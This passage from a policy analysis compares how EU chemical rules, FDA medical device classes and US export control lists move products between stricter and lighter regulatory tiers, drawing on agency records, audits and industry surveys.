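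The EU would need about 175 years to put 1,400 substances on the Candidate List one at a time, at eight entries a year, and listing would only oblige companies to disclose them. It could take less time because a single entry can cover several substances, but the estimate shows why officials wanted another approach. Companies can also switch to similar substances that aren't listed. When the EU put trichloroethylene on the Authorisation List, most of the companies that gave it up switched to perchloroethylene, a closely related chemical with similar hazards. Perchloroethylene is only a "suspected" carcinogen in EU law, so it isn't on the Candidate List. PFAS makers would have thousands of related chemicals to choose from.

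Five countries (Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) proposed on 13 January 2023 to restrict all PFAS together. In a restriction of this kind, officials no longer have to prove that each substance is harmful. They argue that continued release of the whole group is unacceptable because all the substances in it are extremely persistent. The debate then moves to which uses society needs, and for how long.

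The public consultation on the proposed EU-wide PFAS restriction ran from March to September 2023 and drew more than 5,600 comments. ECHA's risk committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026 and found the existing rules insufficient. It wanted any exemptions to come with site-level plans for managing PFAS, consumer labels and emissions reports to ECHA, according to CMS's *Support for EU-wide PFAS restriction with targeted derogations*. The socio-economic committee agreed a draft opinion eight days later and adopted the final version on 19 November 2026, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*.

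The committees agree that the EU needs a broad PFAS restriction, but differ over exemptions. Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* explains that the risk committee favours a full ban on scientific grounds, while the socio-economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses. Much of this difference comes from the committees' separate jobs rather than from a scientific dispute, because only the socio-economic committee has to weigh the harm from being too strict (B in the last section's decision formula).

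Industry bases its case on uses that have no good substitute. A study for the European Parliament's industry committee found that replacing six fluoropolymers (plastics that contain fluorine) and fluorinated gases in aerospace, defence, green energy and semiconductors is often technically impossible. It recommended exemptions without a time limit for critical sectors, as CDX reported. Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026) notes that the socio-economic committee's draft opinion could not say whether a restriction would be proportionate in some sectors, because the evaluation of those uses had not gone far enough. Grouping the substances reduced the number of decisions, but officials still had to assess the uses one by one.

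The Commission must now write the law, and plans to do so in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026). The member states must then consider the text, and the Parliament and the Council can scrutinise it. Companies will then get transition periods. So this proposal has placed no new binding duty since 2021 on makers of PFAS that are not individually restricted, though they have had plenty of warning and may have chosen to stop making them. Some companies have stopped without a ban before. In the United States, the main makers of PFOA, one of the best-known PFAS, agreed to phase it out under a voluntary programme.

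Five and a half years is slow for one restriction but very quick for one that covers several thousand substances. Whether the result is worth it will depend partly on enforcement. In a report published on the same day as the final opinion, the European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks on existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law. Without checks, a binding rule may change less than a voluntary code that customers care about. *EU failing to protect consumers from 'forever chemicals'* (Huppe, 2026) gives an estimate of €52 billion to €84 billion a year for the related healthcare costs in Europe.

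### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced a full revision of REACH in its 2020 chemicals strategy and then postponed it several times. Environmental groups wanted the revision to ban the most harmful kinds of substance from consumer goods without a separate case for each one, and to make companies supply the missing data. Chemical companies worried about the cost of new duties, such as registering polymers, and asked for simpler and more predictable rules.

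A first version of the proposal to revise REACH went to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, in September 2025, and the board rejected it. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue a proposal. She said it would not be adequate to reopen REACH when companies need legal certainty and predictability. The National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) also attributes the decision to political pressure from member states, notably Germany, and from political parties.

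Industry appears to have prevailed over the environmental groups, but the decision also seems to rule out a reform of the authorisation procedure that the plating firms had as much reason to want as anyone. The Commission intends to simplify REACH by amending its annexes, which doesn't require Parliament to pass a new law. It could still demand more data on low-volume substances this way, and the National Law Review warns that changes to annexes can have large effects.

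The chromium(VI) and PFAS restrictions are amendments to an annex, so they can go ahead without the revision. But a substance still starts in the lightest tier and stays there until an authority has enough data and staff to make a case against it.

### Britain's separate list

Great Britain has run its own version of REACH since it left the EU's system at the start of 2021, while Northern Ireland still follows the EU's. Britain inherited the EU's Candidate List of substances of very high concern. The EU has added more than 40 entries since then, which British ministers are not obliged to adopt. Since February 2026 Britain has had its own policy for deciding which substances belong on its list. A manufacturer that sells in both markets may therefore find that an ingredient is listed as a substance of very high concern in the EU but not in Great Britain, even though officials in both places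 have access to the same studies.

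## Official records: medical devices moved between classes

Under REACH, a new chemical starts in the lightest tier and stays there until officials make a case against it. American law automatically puts a new type of medical device in Class III, the strictest, whatever its risk, and the maker has to get it moved to a lower class. This gives the maker a reason to test its product that a chemical company often lacks. But the rule covers only types of device that reached the market after 28 May 1976, and the older ones turned out to be much harder to classify.

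### Classes and routes to market

The FDA has sorted devices into more than 1,700 types and assigned each type to one of three classes (Sarata, 2023, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*). Class I devices, such as elastic bandages and tongue depressors, need only meet the general controls that apply to every device, which include registering with the FDA and following good manufacturing practice. Class II devices, such as powered bone drills, may also have to meet special controls that the FDA writes for that type of device, such as performance tests, label warnings or surveillance after sale. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, keep people alive or could badly injure them, and the FDA can't be confident that general and special controls are enough for them.

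For 510(k) clearance, a maker compares its device with a "predicate", a device that is legally on sale and doesn't need premarket approval. The new device fails if it has a different intended use, or if it uses different technology that raises new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness. Otherwise the maker has to show, from descriptions or performance data, that the two are equivalent. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Medical Devices* (2009), a digital electrocardiograph was cleared by comparison with an analogue one. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison, so a device that the FDA cleared in 2008 could rest on a chain of about twenty comparisons going back to a product from before 1976.

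A maker seeking premarket approval can't rely on a predicate, and the FDA also inspects its factory. In 2005 the FDA spent about $870,000 reviewing a premarket approval application and about $18,200 reviewing a 510(k) submission. In 2009 makers paid routine fees of $200,725 for premarket approval and $3,693 for a 510(k), a similar ratio.

Congress added the De Novo route in 1997 for new devices that have no predicate but are not especially risky. At first a maker could use this route only after the FDA had refused it 510(k) clearance, but since 2012 makers have been able to apply directly. The maker proposes a lower class and, for Class II, suitable special controls. If the FDA agrees, the device becomes the first of a new type and competitors can use it as their predicate, so the first maker pays for much of the evidence that lets them enter the market cheaply.

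Makers listed roughly 50,000 devices with the FDA between 2003 and 2007. GAO found that 67% of them were exempt from any review before sale, 31% went through the 510(k) process and 1% went through premarket approval.

### How the FDA moves a device type

A reclassification applies to a type of device, not to one company's product. The FDA can start the process itself or respond to a maker's petition. To move a type from Class III to Class II, it must have evidence that general and special controls together are enough to make the device reasonably safe and effective. Moving a type from Class II to Class III requires evidence that those controls are not enough. The evidence must generally be public, but the best data on a Class III device are often in its maker's confidential application. The FDA can use much of that data starting six years after it approves the device.

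Until 2012, the FDA had to use rulemaking to reclassify a device type that already had a class. It published a proposed rule, took comments and published a final rule. Major rules also needed approval from the health department and the White House budget office. A 2012 law replaced rulemaking with an administrative order. The FDA now publishes a proposed order with a summary of the evidence, holds a public meeting of an expert panel, considers comments and issues a final order. The panel meeting had previously been optional, and it still is for newer devices that went into Class III automatically. FDA (2018) estimated that writing the new procedures into its regulations would cost about $240,000 a year, including extra panel meetings, and save about $6,000.

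Orders can also be slow. In 2005 someone petitioned the FDA to reclassify non-invasive bone growth stimulators, which use electromagnetic fields or ultrasound to help fractures heal. A panel met in 2006, and the petitioner then withdrew. According to FDA's *Physical Medicine Devices; Reclassification of Non-Invasive Bone Growth Stimulators* (2026), the agency identified the devices as candidates in 2015 and published a proposed order in August 2020. A panel met the next month and generally agreed that the devices belonged in Class II. The FDA issued the final order in April 2026, more than five and a half years after the proposal and about 21 years after the petition.

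The FDA can also overrule its panel. In 2022 the agency proposed to move two kinds of device that help dermatologists decide whether to biopsy a suspicious mole. Most panel members thought there was too little information to write special controls, and several wanted studies of the devices in ordinary practice. The FDA disagreed and moved the devices to Class II in March 2026. The Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) shows that the panel still had some influence on the result. The final special controls require devices to detect more than 90% of the lesions most likely to spread, unless the maker can justify another figure. Makers must also collect data after sale unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is sufficient.

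### The temporary exception

Congress passed the modern device law in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, was linked to at least 16 deaths. More than 170 types of device already on sale went into Class III. Requiring premarket approval for all of them at once would have interrupted patients' access, so the FDA let these devices and newer equivalents use the 510(k) process until it settled the class of each type.

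By the late 1980s the FDA still hadn't settled the class of many device types. A 1990 law required it to collect safety data from manufacturers and decide the class of each remaining type by December 1995. In 1994 the FDA published a strategy covering 117 types. It judged that 15 of them posed an unreasonably high risk and planned to propose requiring premarket approval for those by 1996. The strategy gave no dates for finishing the work.

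GAO found that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices through the 510(k) process, more than the 170 new devices to which it gave full premarket approval. The cleared devices included hip joints and automated external defibrillators. The FDA's databases listed 66% of the 228 submissions as implantable, life-sustaining or otherwise of significant risk, compared with 25% of cleared Class II submissions. Thirty-nine of the 228 were for device types that the FDA had put in its highest-risk group in 1994. When GAO asked for a completion date, FDA officials would not give one and said they would act as resources and priorities allowed.

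Lack of funding is a plausible reason for the delay. Reviewing those 228 submissions as applications for premarket approval would have cost the FDA nearly 50 times as much, based on the agency's own average costs. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes a persistent gap between what Congress told the FDA to do and what Congress funded. Manufacturers also put little pressure on the agency, since they had good reason to prefer the interim tier.

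In late 2009, the FDA launched the 515 Program Initiative, named after a section of the device law, to cover the 26 device regulations that were still open. The initiative finished in 2019. *Medical device risk (re)classification* (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023) examined the results. The FDA kept ten device types in Class III and required premarket approval for them, which made manufacturers' duties much stricter without changing the class. It moved ten to Class II and split the other six, putting some uses or designs in Class II and the rest in Class III. The dates below come mainly from the FDA's *515 Project Status*.

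| Year of final decision | Kept in Class III | Split | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 2013–2014 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2015–2016 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 2018–2019 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 10 |

Half of the decisions took more than about five years from the start of the programme, and the last took ten. All of them came at least 35 years after the 1976 law. Decisions to keep a type in Class III tended to come first. This might mean that officials found it easier to justify Class III than to design controls for a lower class, or that they started with the obvious cases, such as pacemaker parts. The 2012 law replaced rules with orders, but this doesn't seem to have sped things up. The FDA issued seven final rules before the law took effect, and took another seven years to issue orders on the other 19 types.

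Defibrillators show why a product might stay in the strict tier. In the three years before the FDA decided to keep them there, makers had issued more than 40 recalls affecting over two million devices. Some commenters feared that premarket approval would make defibrillators scarcer and more expensive. The FDA gave makers a 15-month extension so that hospitals and public places would not run short.

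The FDA split one device type in two to correct a bad comparison. To obtain 510(k) clearance for small heart pumps that doctors insert through a blood vessel, makers had compared them with the pumps used during bypass surgery. The FDA decided that the two kinds differed significantly and that there was too little evidence for the inserted pumps. It moved the bypass pumps down to Class II, kept the inserted pumps in Class III and required premarket approval for them.

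The evidence behind the 26 decisions was thin. Mooghali and colleagues found that none rested on a new clinical study, although many of the devices had been in wide use for decades. The FDA's panels agreed with the final class in 25 cases, and in the other the panel had met before important evidence came out. The panels had the same poor evidence, so their agreement offers only limited reassurance. The FDA ordered further studies after sale for only two types, both of which stayed in Class III. In its final decisions, it ordered none for the types it moved to the lighter tier, which included four implants and two life-sustaining devices.

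The interim tier had failed to produce the information needed to end it. Devices stayed on sale for forty years, but nobody required their makers to run trials, so officials learned much less from those years than they could have.

### Reclassifications since 2013

In the table below, the figures through 2025 come from the annual count in FDA's *Reclassification*, which lists most entries by product code, a three-letter label for a kind of device. The 2026 figure is the number of product codes in the three final orders described below the table.

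| Year | Moved down | Moved up | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3 | 0 | Balloon pumps that support the heart (down, for some uses) |
| 2014 | 4 | 1 | Stair-climbing wheelchairs (down), tanning lamps (up) |
| 2015 | 3 | 0 | Electrical salivary stimulators (down) |
| 2016 | 10 | 2 | External pacemakers (down), surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse (up) |
| 2017 | 0 | 2 | Influenza antigen tests (up) |
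| 2018 | 3 | 0 | Electroconvulsive therapy devices (down, for some uses) |
| 2019 | 1 | 0 | Cranial electrotherapy stimulators (down, for some uses) |
| 2020 | 1 | 0 | Software that detects disease in medical images (down) |
| 2021 | 3 | 5 | Hepatitis C tests (down), surgical staplers and blood lancets (up) |
| 2022–2023 | 0 | 0 | |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | Cytomegalovirus tests (down) |
| 2025 | 3 | 0 | Hepatitis B tests (down) |
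| 2026 | 8 | 0 | Skin-lesion devices, bone growth stimulators, some cancer tests (down) |
| Total | 41 | 10 | |

In August 2026, 14 months after proposing the change, the FDA moved a group of tests from Class III to Class II. The tests help doctors choose a cancer drug. With the skin-lesion devices and the bone growth stimulators, that makes three orders covering eight product codes. The 2026 total may be higher, because *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's news list, also has reclassification notices for a breast-imaging system in August and another group of cancer tests in November. The list gives only titles, which don't show whether a notice is a proposal or a final order.

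Other FDA proposals to reclassify devices are still pending. In November 2025 the agency proposed moving a much wider group of genetic cancer tests to Class II, and it had not finalised this by early September 2026, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog. In 2026 it also proposed moving equipment for detecting bladder cancer from Class III to Class II.

The FDA has moved four entries down for every one up, but this ratio overstates how lenient it has been. More than half of the down-classifications to 2025 came from clearing the 1976 backlog. The table also leaves out the old device types that the FDA kept in Class III while first requiring premarket approval, even though this increased their makers' duties more than any other change. The ten entries that moved up reflect only six decisions, because blood lancets account for four entries and mesh for two.

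The table also misses a lot of movement in the other direction. It does not count De Novo decisions, each of which takes a new device out of Class III. On 9 September 2026 alone, the FDA's news list had eight notices classifying new types of device, including a tool for protecting the oesophagus during heart surgery. The table also omits exemptions, which may matter more to a maker than a change of class. The FDA can stop requiring 510(k) clearance for a device type while leaving it in Class II, and in February 2026 it published a list of Class II devices it planned to exempt. In June it told makers of certain unclassified low-risk devices that it did not expect 510(k) submissions for them, as 24x7 (2026) reported.

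Moving a device to a higher risk class doesn't always lead to further action. Twelve years after the FDA moved tanning lamps to Class II, it withdrew a separate plan to restrict their sale and use.

### What recalls can tell us

Recalls are the simplest way to check whether the lighter 510(k) route is safe enough. The most serious recalls, in which a device could well cause serious injury or death, are called Class I, although Class I devices are the safest kind. Diana Zuckerman and two colleagues counted 113 Class I recalls between 2005 and 2009, and found that 71% involved devices cleared through 510(k) and 19% involved devices with premarket approval.

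Nearly all devices that undergo review go through the lighter route, so its large share of serious recalls is not strong evidence against it. In GAO's figures for 2003 to 2007, new devices with premarket approval were only about 1% of everything the FDA let onto the market after a review. Devices in the strict tier therefore had far more than their share of serious recalls. That doesn't show that premarket approval fails, because a fault in a heart valve is more likely to kill someone than the same sort of fault in a thermometer. Recall rates depend on both the quality of the review and the danger of the product, and the tiers are meant to group the dangerous products together.

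A comparison within the 515 Program avoids some of this problem. Of the 16 device types that the FDA moved down or split, four had already had at least one recall of the most serious kind. Three of those four had another after the decision, while none of the other 12 had any. The numbers are very small, but past recalls seem to have been a fairly good warning of later ones. The worst case was the balloon pump, which had 18 of these recalls before its reclassification and 69 afterwards. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting or several entries for one fault, and nobody knows how many recalls there would have been if the pump had stayed wholly in Class III.

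Mooghali and colleagues also cite research that found a higher risk of serious recalls for devices whose predicates had themselves been recalled. A likely reason, identified by the Institute of Medicine, is that the law makes the FDA accept any legally marketed device as a predicate, so a mistaken clearance can be repeated in every later device that depends on it. Mooghali and colleagues suggest setting a number of serious recalls at which the FDA would consider moving a Class II device type to Class III.

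All recall data depend on someone noticing a fault and reporting it. According to RAPS's *FDA sees uptick in class I recalls in 2025* (2026), an FDA official told a 2026 conference that the most serious recalls had risen by 232% between 2020 and 2025. The rise could reflect worse devices or more honest companies, and the figure doesn't separate the two routes to market. Injury reports have the same weakness. The Institute of Medicine warned that where surveillance is poor, a lack of reported injuries is weak evidence that a device is safe. This matters here because Congress in 1976 relied mainly on rules that apply after sale, and did not intend the 510(k) process to be a major barrier.

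### The EU's moving deadlines

The EU moved many devices to higher risk classes at once and then couldn't process them. Under its old directives, most medical software was in Class I, where makers declare their own compliance. The 2017 device regulation put software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in at least Class IIa, and in Class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. It also moved some implants, such as spinal disc replacements, to Class III. Devices in Class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

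The EU's Medical Device Regulation was due to apply from May 2020, but legislators postponed it by a year because of the pandemic. Legacy products with certificates under the old law could stay on sale until May 2024. Software in the old Class I had no certificates, so its makers originally had to comply by May 2020, but a correction to the text in December 2019 gave them until 2024 as well. There were too few notified bodies, and by October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. In March 2023 the EU moved the deadline again, to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. To qualify, a maker had to have applied to a notified body by May 2024.

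A medical app that the EU moved to a higher risk class in 2017 can stay on sale under the old rules for eleven years if its maker does not significantly change its design or purpose. This condition is a sensible way to stop companies from selling new products as old ones, but it also gives them a reason to put off improvements. That could be a considerable drawback for software, which usually needs frequent updates.

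In December 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. The proposal would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and lower the class of some products, including some software and reusable surgical instruments. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to it. If it becomes law before the end of 2028, some legacy products could return to a lower class without ever having met the requirements of the higher one. Makers that paid early for certification would have reason to feel cheated, and others would learn that waiting can be to their advantage.

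### Changes approved in advance

A device that learns or receives updates could stop matching the evidence on which the FDA cleared it. The FDA usually reviews changes as they come. In its order on skin-lesion devices, the agency notes that the two products already approved have algorithms that don't change with use. A device whose algorithm did change would very likely raise new questions about safety, and so would probably not count as equivalent to them. A maker that deliberately alters a cleared device's algorithm needs a new clearance if the change is large enough.

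Reviewing every significant update separately would be slow for AI software. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. For example, if software for measuring the heart on ultrasound scans works with two brands of scanner, its maker could plan to retrain it for a third, using a set number of new scans and a minimum accuracy. The maker can release the retrained version without another submission if it meets that standard. The ordinary rules apply if it falls short or if the maker wants the software to do something the plan doesn't cover.

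The plan moves part of the official decision to an earlier date, when the FDA can still refuse the device. It also gives makers less reason to avoid improvements than the EU's transition does. But the FDA has to judge a change that nobody has made yet, and then relies on the maker to run the tests honestly and keep its own records of the results.

The FDA has started to build predetermined change control plans into its device classes. In June 2026 it classified a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from medical images as Class II, and made such a plan part of the type's definition (FDA 2026). In October it published hypothetical examples of plans for novel devices. There is little public evidence on how many updates makers have released under such plans, or whether devices with plans have more recalls than those without. In August the FDA had also asked for comments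 on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, whose possible outputs are much harder to list in advance than new brands of scanner.

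## Official records: dual-use goods moved between export control lists

A single agency classifies American medical devices, but exporters deal with two: the State Department, which runs the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department, which runs the less restrictive Commerce Control List. A product's list can determine whether foreign customers want it. Many entries on the Commerce list also depend on a numerical threshold, such as a computer's speed, that ordinary products tend to reach over time.

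### From a voluntary arrangement to binding lists

Much of the Commerce list starts as a voluntary agreement between governments. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 members, keeps common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. The members agree on changes by consensus, and each government then writes them into its own law. Wassenaar has no penalties for exporters, but a criminal breach of the American rules can bring up to 20 years in prison.

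McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, contrast Wassenaar with CoCom, its Cold War predecessor, whose members could block one another's exports. Under Wassenaar, each government makes its own licensing decisions. Members report refusals to the group, but a member can still sell what another has refused to sell. A stricter government may therefore lose the sale without keeping the item from the buyer. American companies have made this argument in most of the disputes described below.

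Consensus also gives every member a veto. Russia is a member, and the others have found it hard to agree on new entries since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In September 2024 the United States put quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment on its own list instead, and offered licence-free trade to countries that adopted equivalent controls. Even after members agree on an entry, national adoption can stall, as it did in the United States for "intrusion software".

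The two American lists differ in paperwork as well as strictness. A company that makes anything on the Munitions List must register with the State Department and pay a yearly fee, even if it never exports. The Commerce Department charges nothing for a licence application, and its licences normally last four years. An exception called Strategic Trade Authorization also lets companies send many items to 36 friendly countries without a licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department is meant to review an application within 90 days, including the time needed to settle any disagreement between departments.

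### Items with no settled place

Exporters normally classify their own products. A company can ask the State Department which list applies by filing a commodity jurisdiction request, and State consults the Defense and Commerce Departments before it rules. If the product clearly belongs under Commerce's rules, the company can ask Commerce which entry applies.

Some companies don't ask for a ruling on which list covers their product. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), a survey by the Commerce Department office that runs the list, one company said a Canadian satellite supplier had wanted to buy its magnets and had told it they were not controlled. The company found the rules hard to decipher and turned down the sale, in effect putting its own product in the stricter tier. Another company had obtained rulings that some of its products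 belonged under Commerce, and sold those in place of products that might have needed a State licence.

Since 2012, Commerce has also been able to give a new item that is on neither list a temporary classification, 0Y521, if it thinks the item offers a significant military or intelligence advantage or needs control for foreign policy reasons. (The Y stands for a letter that shows the kind of item, such as D for software.) Exports then need a licence for every country except Canada. The status lasts for a year, during which officials are supposed to persuade other countries to control the item too. If Commerce doesn't extend the status and officials haven't found the item a permanent place, it drops off the list. In January 2020 Commerce used this classification for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, and a year later it extended the control.

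The 0Y521 classification is almost the reverse of the interim tier for old medical devices, which had light requirements and no expiry date. An exporter with a 0Y521 item has good reason to press for a decision, and the control lapses if officials do nothing.

Commerce can also write to a single company and tell it that a particular product now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once and binds only that company, and Commerce doesn't have to publish it. In August 2022 it sent letters to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD about their most powerful AI chips. The public found out because the companies told their investors. Six weeks later Commerce issued a general rule. Acting quickly is useful when a company could ship a year's stock during a consultation, but competitors with similar products may not know whether those products need a licence.

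### Commercial satellites

Communications satellites have moved in both directions. In 1996 the government moved commercial ones from the Munitions List to the Commerce list to reduce the burden on industry. That year a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built Intelsat satellite failed at launch. Engineers from the American companies Loral and Hughes reviewed the failure with Chinese engineers. A Defense Department investigation led officials to believe that the review had probably helped China find the fault in its rocket. A House of Representatives committee concluded that the companies had committed a serious violation by providing a defence service without a licence.

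Congress responded with a 1998 law that put satellites and related items back on the Munitions List from 1999 and took away the President's power to move them again. By the committee's own account, though, the companies had broken existing rules. The damage came from advice about a rocket, not from the satellite. It isn't obvious that a stricter tier for satellites would have prevented it.

The law did require American officials to monitor launches in most foreign countries, which addressed the problem more directly, but the requirement matched the risks poorly. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) gives an example from Russia. Once a satellite was on its rocket, the manufacturer still had to provide security for the specially made table that had held it, but the law did not require monitoring when American and Russian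 engineers discussed how to modify a Russian engine for a new American rocket.

The two departments had reviewed the whole category at Congress's request and identified two types of satellite that were not purely defence-related: communications satellites without classified components, and remote sensing satellites (which photograph or measure the Earth) below certain performance limits. Over 15 years, satellite television and mapping had become ordinary civilian businesses, and suppliers in other countries sold equivalent equipment. The United States was the only spacefaring country that still treated all commercial satellites as munitions.

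The departments acknowledged that a country with little experience in space could use these satellites for basic military communications or for jamming. They supported moving them to the Commerce list only if it had adequate safeguards, and argued that it could be strict with some destinations and lenient with allies. They also thought that strict controls could leave American officials knowing less, because foreign builders who avoided American parts no longer had to tell the United States anything. The administration had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted its authority back. But the Defense Department's support is better evidence than Commerce's would have been, because the Defense Department would have to face any enemy that benefited from a mistake.

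Congress returned the authority in early 2013, on condition that the government refuse exports of these items to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. The Defense Department then reviewed the category. An item stayed on the Munitions List if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical advantage and was available almost nowhere else. Sixteen technologies stayed, along with satellites for purposes such as missile tracking. The items that moved in 2014 included hundreds of thousands of parts.

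The down-classification came 15 years after the up-classification, and for most of that time no official had the power to make it, whatever the evidence. The decision formula in the theory section requires strong evidence before a product enters a tier this hard to leave, but Congress had only one launch failure and a scandal.

### What the satellite makers reported

The cost of those 15 years is hard to establish. In 2007, the Bureau of Industry and Security found that the American share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing had fallen from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. It estimated the sales lost to munitions rules at $588 million a year between 2003 and 2006. Foreign competitors had started advertising satellites as "ITAR-free", a reference to the regulations that govern the Munitions List. Market share fell after the change of tier, but European manufacturers were also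 improving and telecoms companies were cutting their spending, so the controls can't account for the whole decline.

The 2014 assessment was much larger. Answering was compulsory, which avoids some of the trouble DSIT had with reluctant smart-device makers. The bureau sent its questionnaire in June 2012, and by April 2013 it had 3,780 completed responses from companies, universities, non-profit organisations and government agencies. Of these respondents, 995 had used the export control system for space products between 2009 and 2012, and the bureau asked them whether the controls had caused them to lose sales to foreign competitors.

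About 35% of the 995 respondents reported losses. Each picked a range for its total loss over the four years, and the bureau added up the lower and upper ends to get a combined loss of $988 million to $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. Most of the losses were small. Of these respondents, 226 reported losses below $2 million and 34 reported losses above $10 million. Two reported more than $100 million each, together at least a fifth of the lower total.

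| Reported effect of export controls | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Avoided exports under the State Department's rules | 336 |
| Avoided exports under the Commerce Department's rules | 201 |
| Faced new foreign competitors that the controls had helped to create | 128 |
| Changed their research spending | 100 |
| Abandoned or altered a line of business | 83 |
| Moved production or research abroad | 19 |

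These answers are good evidence of how companies saw the rules, but weaker evidence of what the rules cost. One company described itself as foreign customers' "supplier of last choice". A company that loses a contract doesn't always know why the customer went elsewhere, and it is more comfortable to blame export controls than price or quality. Two American bidders could report the same lost contract. The respondents also knew that the government was considering looser rules, which most of them wanted. But the total leaves out companies that never tried to export, so it could be too low.

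The survey also does not clearly separate the two lists. The lost-sales question covered both sets of rules, and 27 of the 201 respondents that avoided Commerce's rules cited the State Department's rules in their explanations. The bureau estimated that 1,941 respondents might benefit from reform. That figure counts respondents making at least one product in a category that might move, and is not a forecast of sales. The survey did not try to measure whether the stricter list had kept anything useful from a hostile army.

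### Enforcement after items moved

Satellites were part of a review of the whole Munitions List that the Obama administration began in 2009. Officials rewrote the list category by category, replacing catch-all descriptions with measurable ones, and moved less sensitive items to Commerce's control. FreightWaves' *Compliance 360* reported that they had finished 15 of the 21 categories. Eric Hirschhorn, the Commerce official in charge, said then that the agencies had to keep revising the lists or find themselves 10 to 15 years out of date.

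Moving an item to Commerce left the maximum criminal penalty at 20 years in prison but gave officials less information about makers and exports. The State Department registers all munitions makers and licenses nearly every export. After a move, a maker no longer has to register for that item, and many sales to allies require no application. Officials therefore rely more on checks after the sale, which fall largely to Commerce's investigators, working with the Department of Homeland Security. The administration had considered merging Commerce's criminal investigators into Homeland Security, which would have separated them from the licensing specialists who know the products, but they were still at Commerce in 2020.

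In its budget request for 2017, the bureau said the reform had increased the burden on its licensing and enforcement staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bureau had a reason to say this when asking for money, but hundreds of thousands of extra parts probably did add some work. The record for computers, which the Commerce list had covered for years, suggests how hard checks after a sale can be. In January 2002, about 700 inspections of exported computers were outstanding, though some were for machines that no longer needed a licence. China had refused access to advanced computers. In the late 1990s, Russia evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. It took two years of negotiation to get them moved to a commercial centre.

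### A speed limit for computers

From the early 1990s, an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The main source for these limits is McLoughlin and Fergusson.

| Year | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
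| Early 2000 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limits, selling an office PC to a Chinese company could have required a licence. As computers get faster, a fixed limit steadily moves ordinary products into a higher risk class without anyone deciding that they belong there. Each time officials raise the limit, they move all products between the old and new limits into a lower class, also without reviewing them individually.

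Congress worried that officials were raising the limits too easily. A 1997 law required the President to justify each increase in writing, addressing whether foreign companies sold such computers, what military uses they had, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO audited the justifications and repeatedly found them inadequate.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examined the 1996 increase, which officials had based on a Stanford University study. The study concluded that fast computers had become too widely available to control, but GAO found that the study lacked the evidence to support this. GAO also testified that American manufacturers had lost no sales to foreign competitors in the group of countries that included China and Russia. Companies evidently don't always claim losses when asked, which makes the space survey somewhat more credible.

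The 2002 increase had an even weaker basis. An industry coalition asked for it, and its representatives told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market early that year. The President's report named ten companies that would make them. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was doing so (*Export Controls*, 2002). Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such machines. The United States also raised the limit without the agreement of the other Wassenaar members, and State Department officials feared that this would make later agreements harder to reach.

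In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS, which by then almost everyone considered a poor measure of real performance. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not determine why officials had chosen the new limit over the alternatives. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export subject to extensive conditions. Under the new limit, 28 of them could go to China, India or Russia without a licence or conditions.

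The Defense Department replied that nobody could list every military use of every computer in such a fast-changing field, and that most machines were obsolete within three to six years. GAO answered that a machine too old for the American government might still be very useful to another government. I find both points persuasive, and they don't conflict.

 The audits establish that officials justified the increases badly, which is not the same as showing that the increases were wrong.

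### AI chips built to fit under the limit

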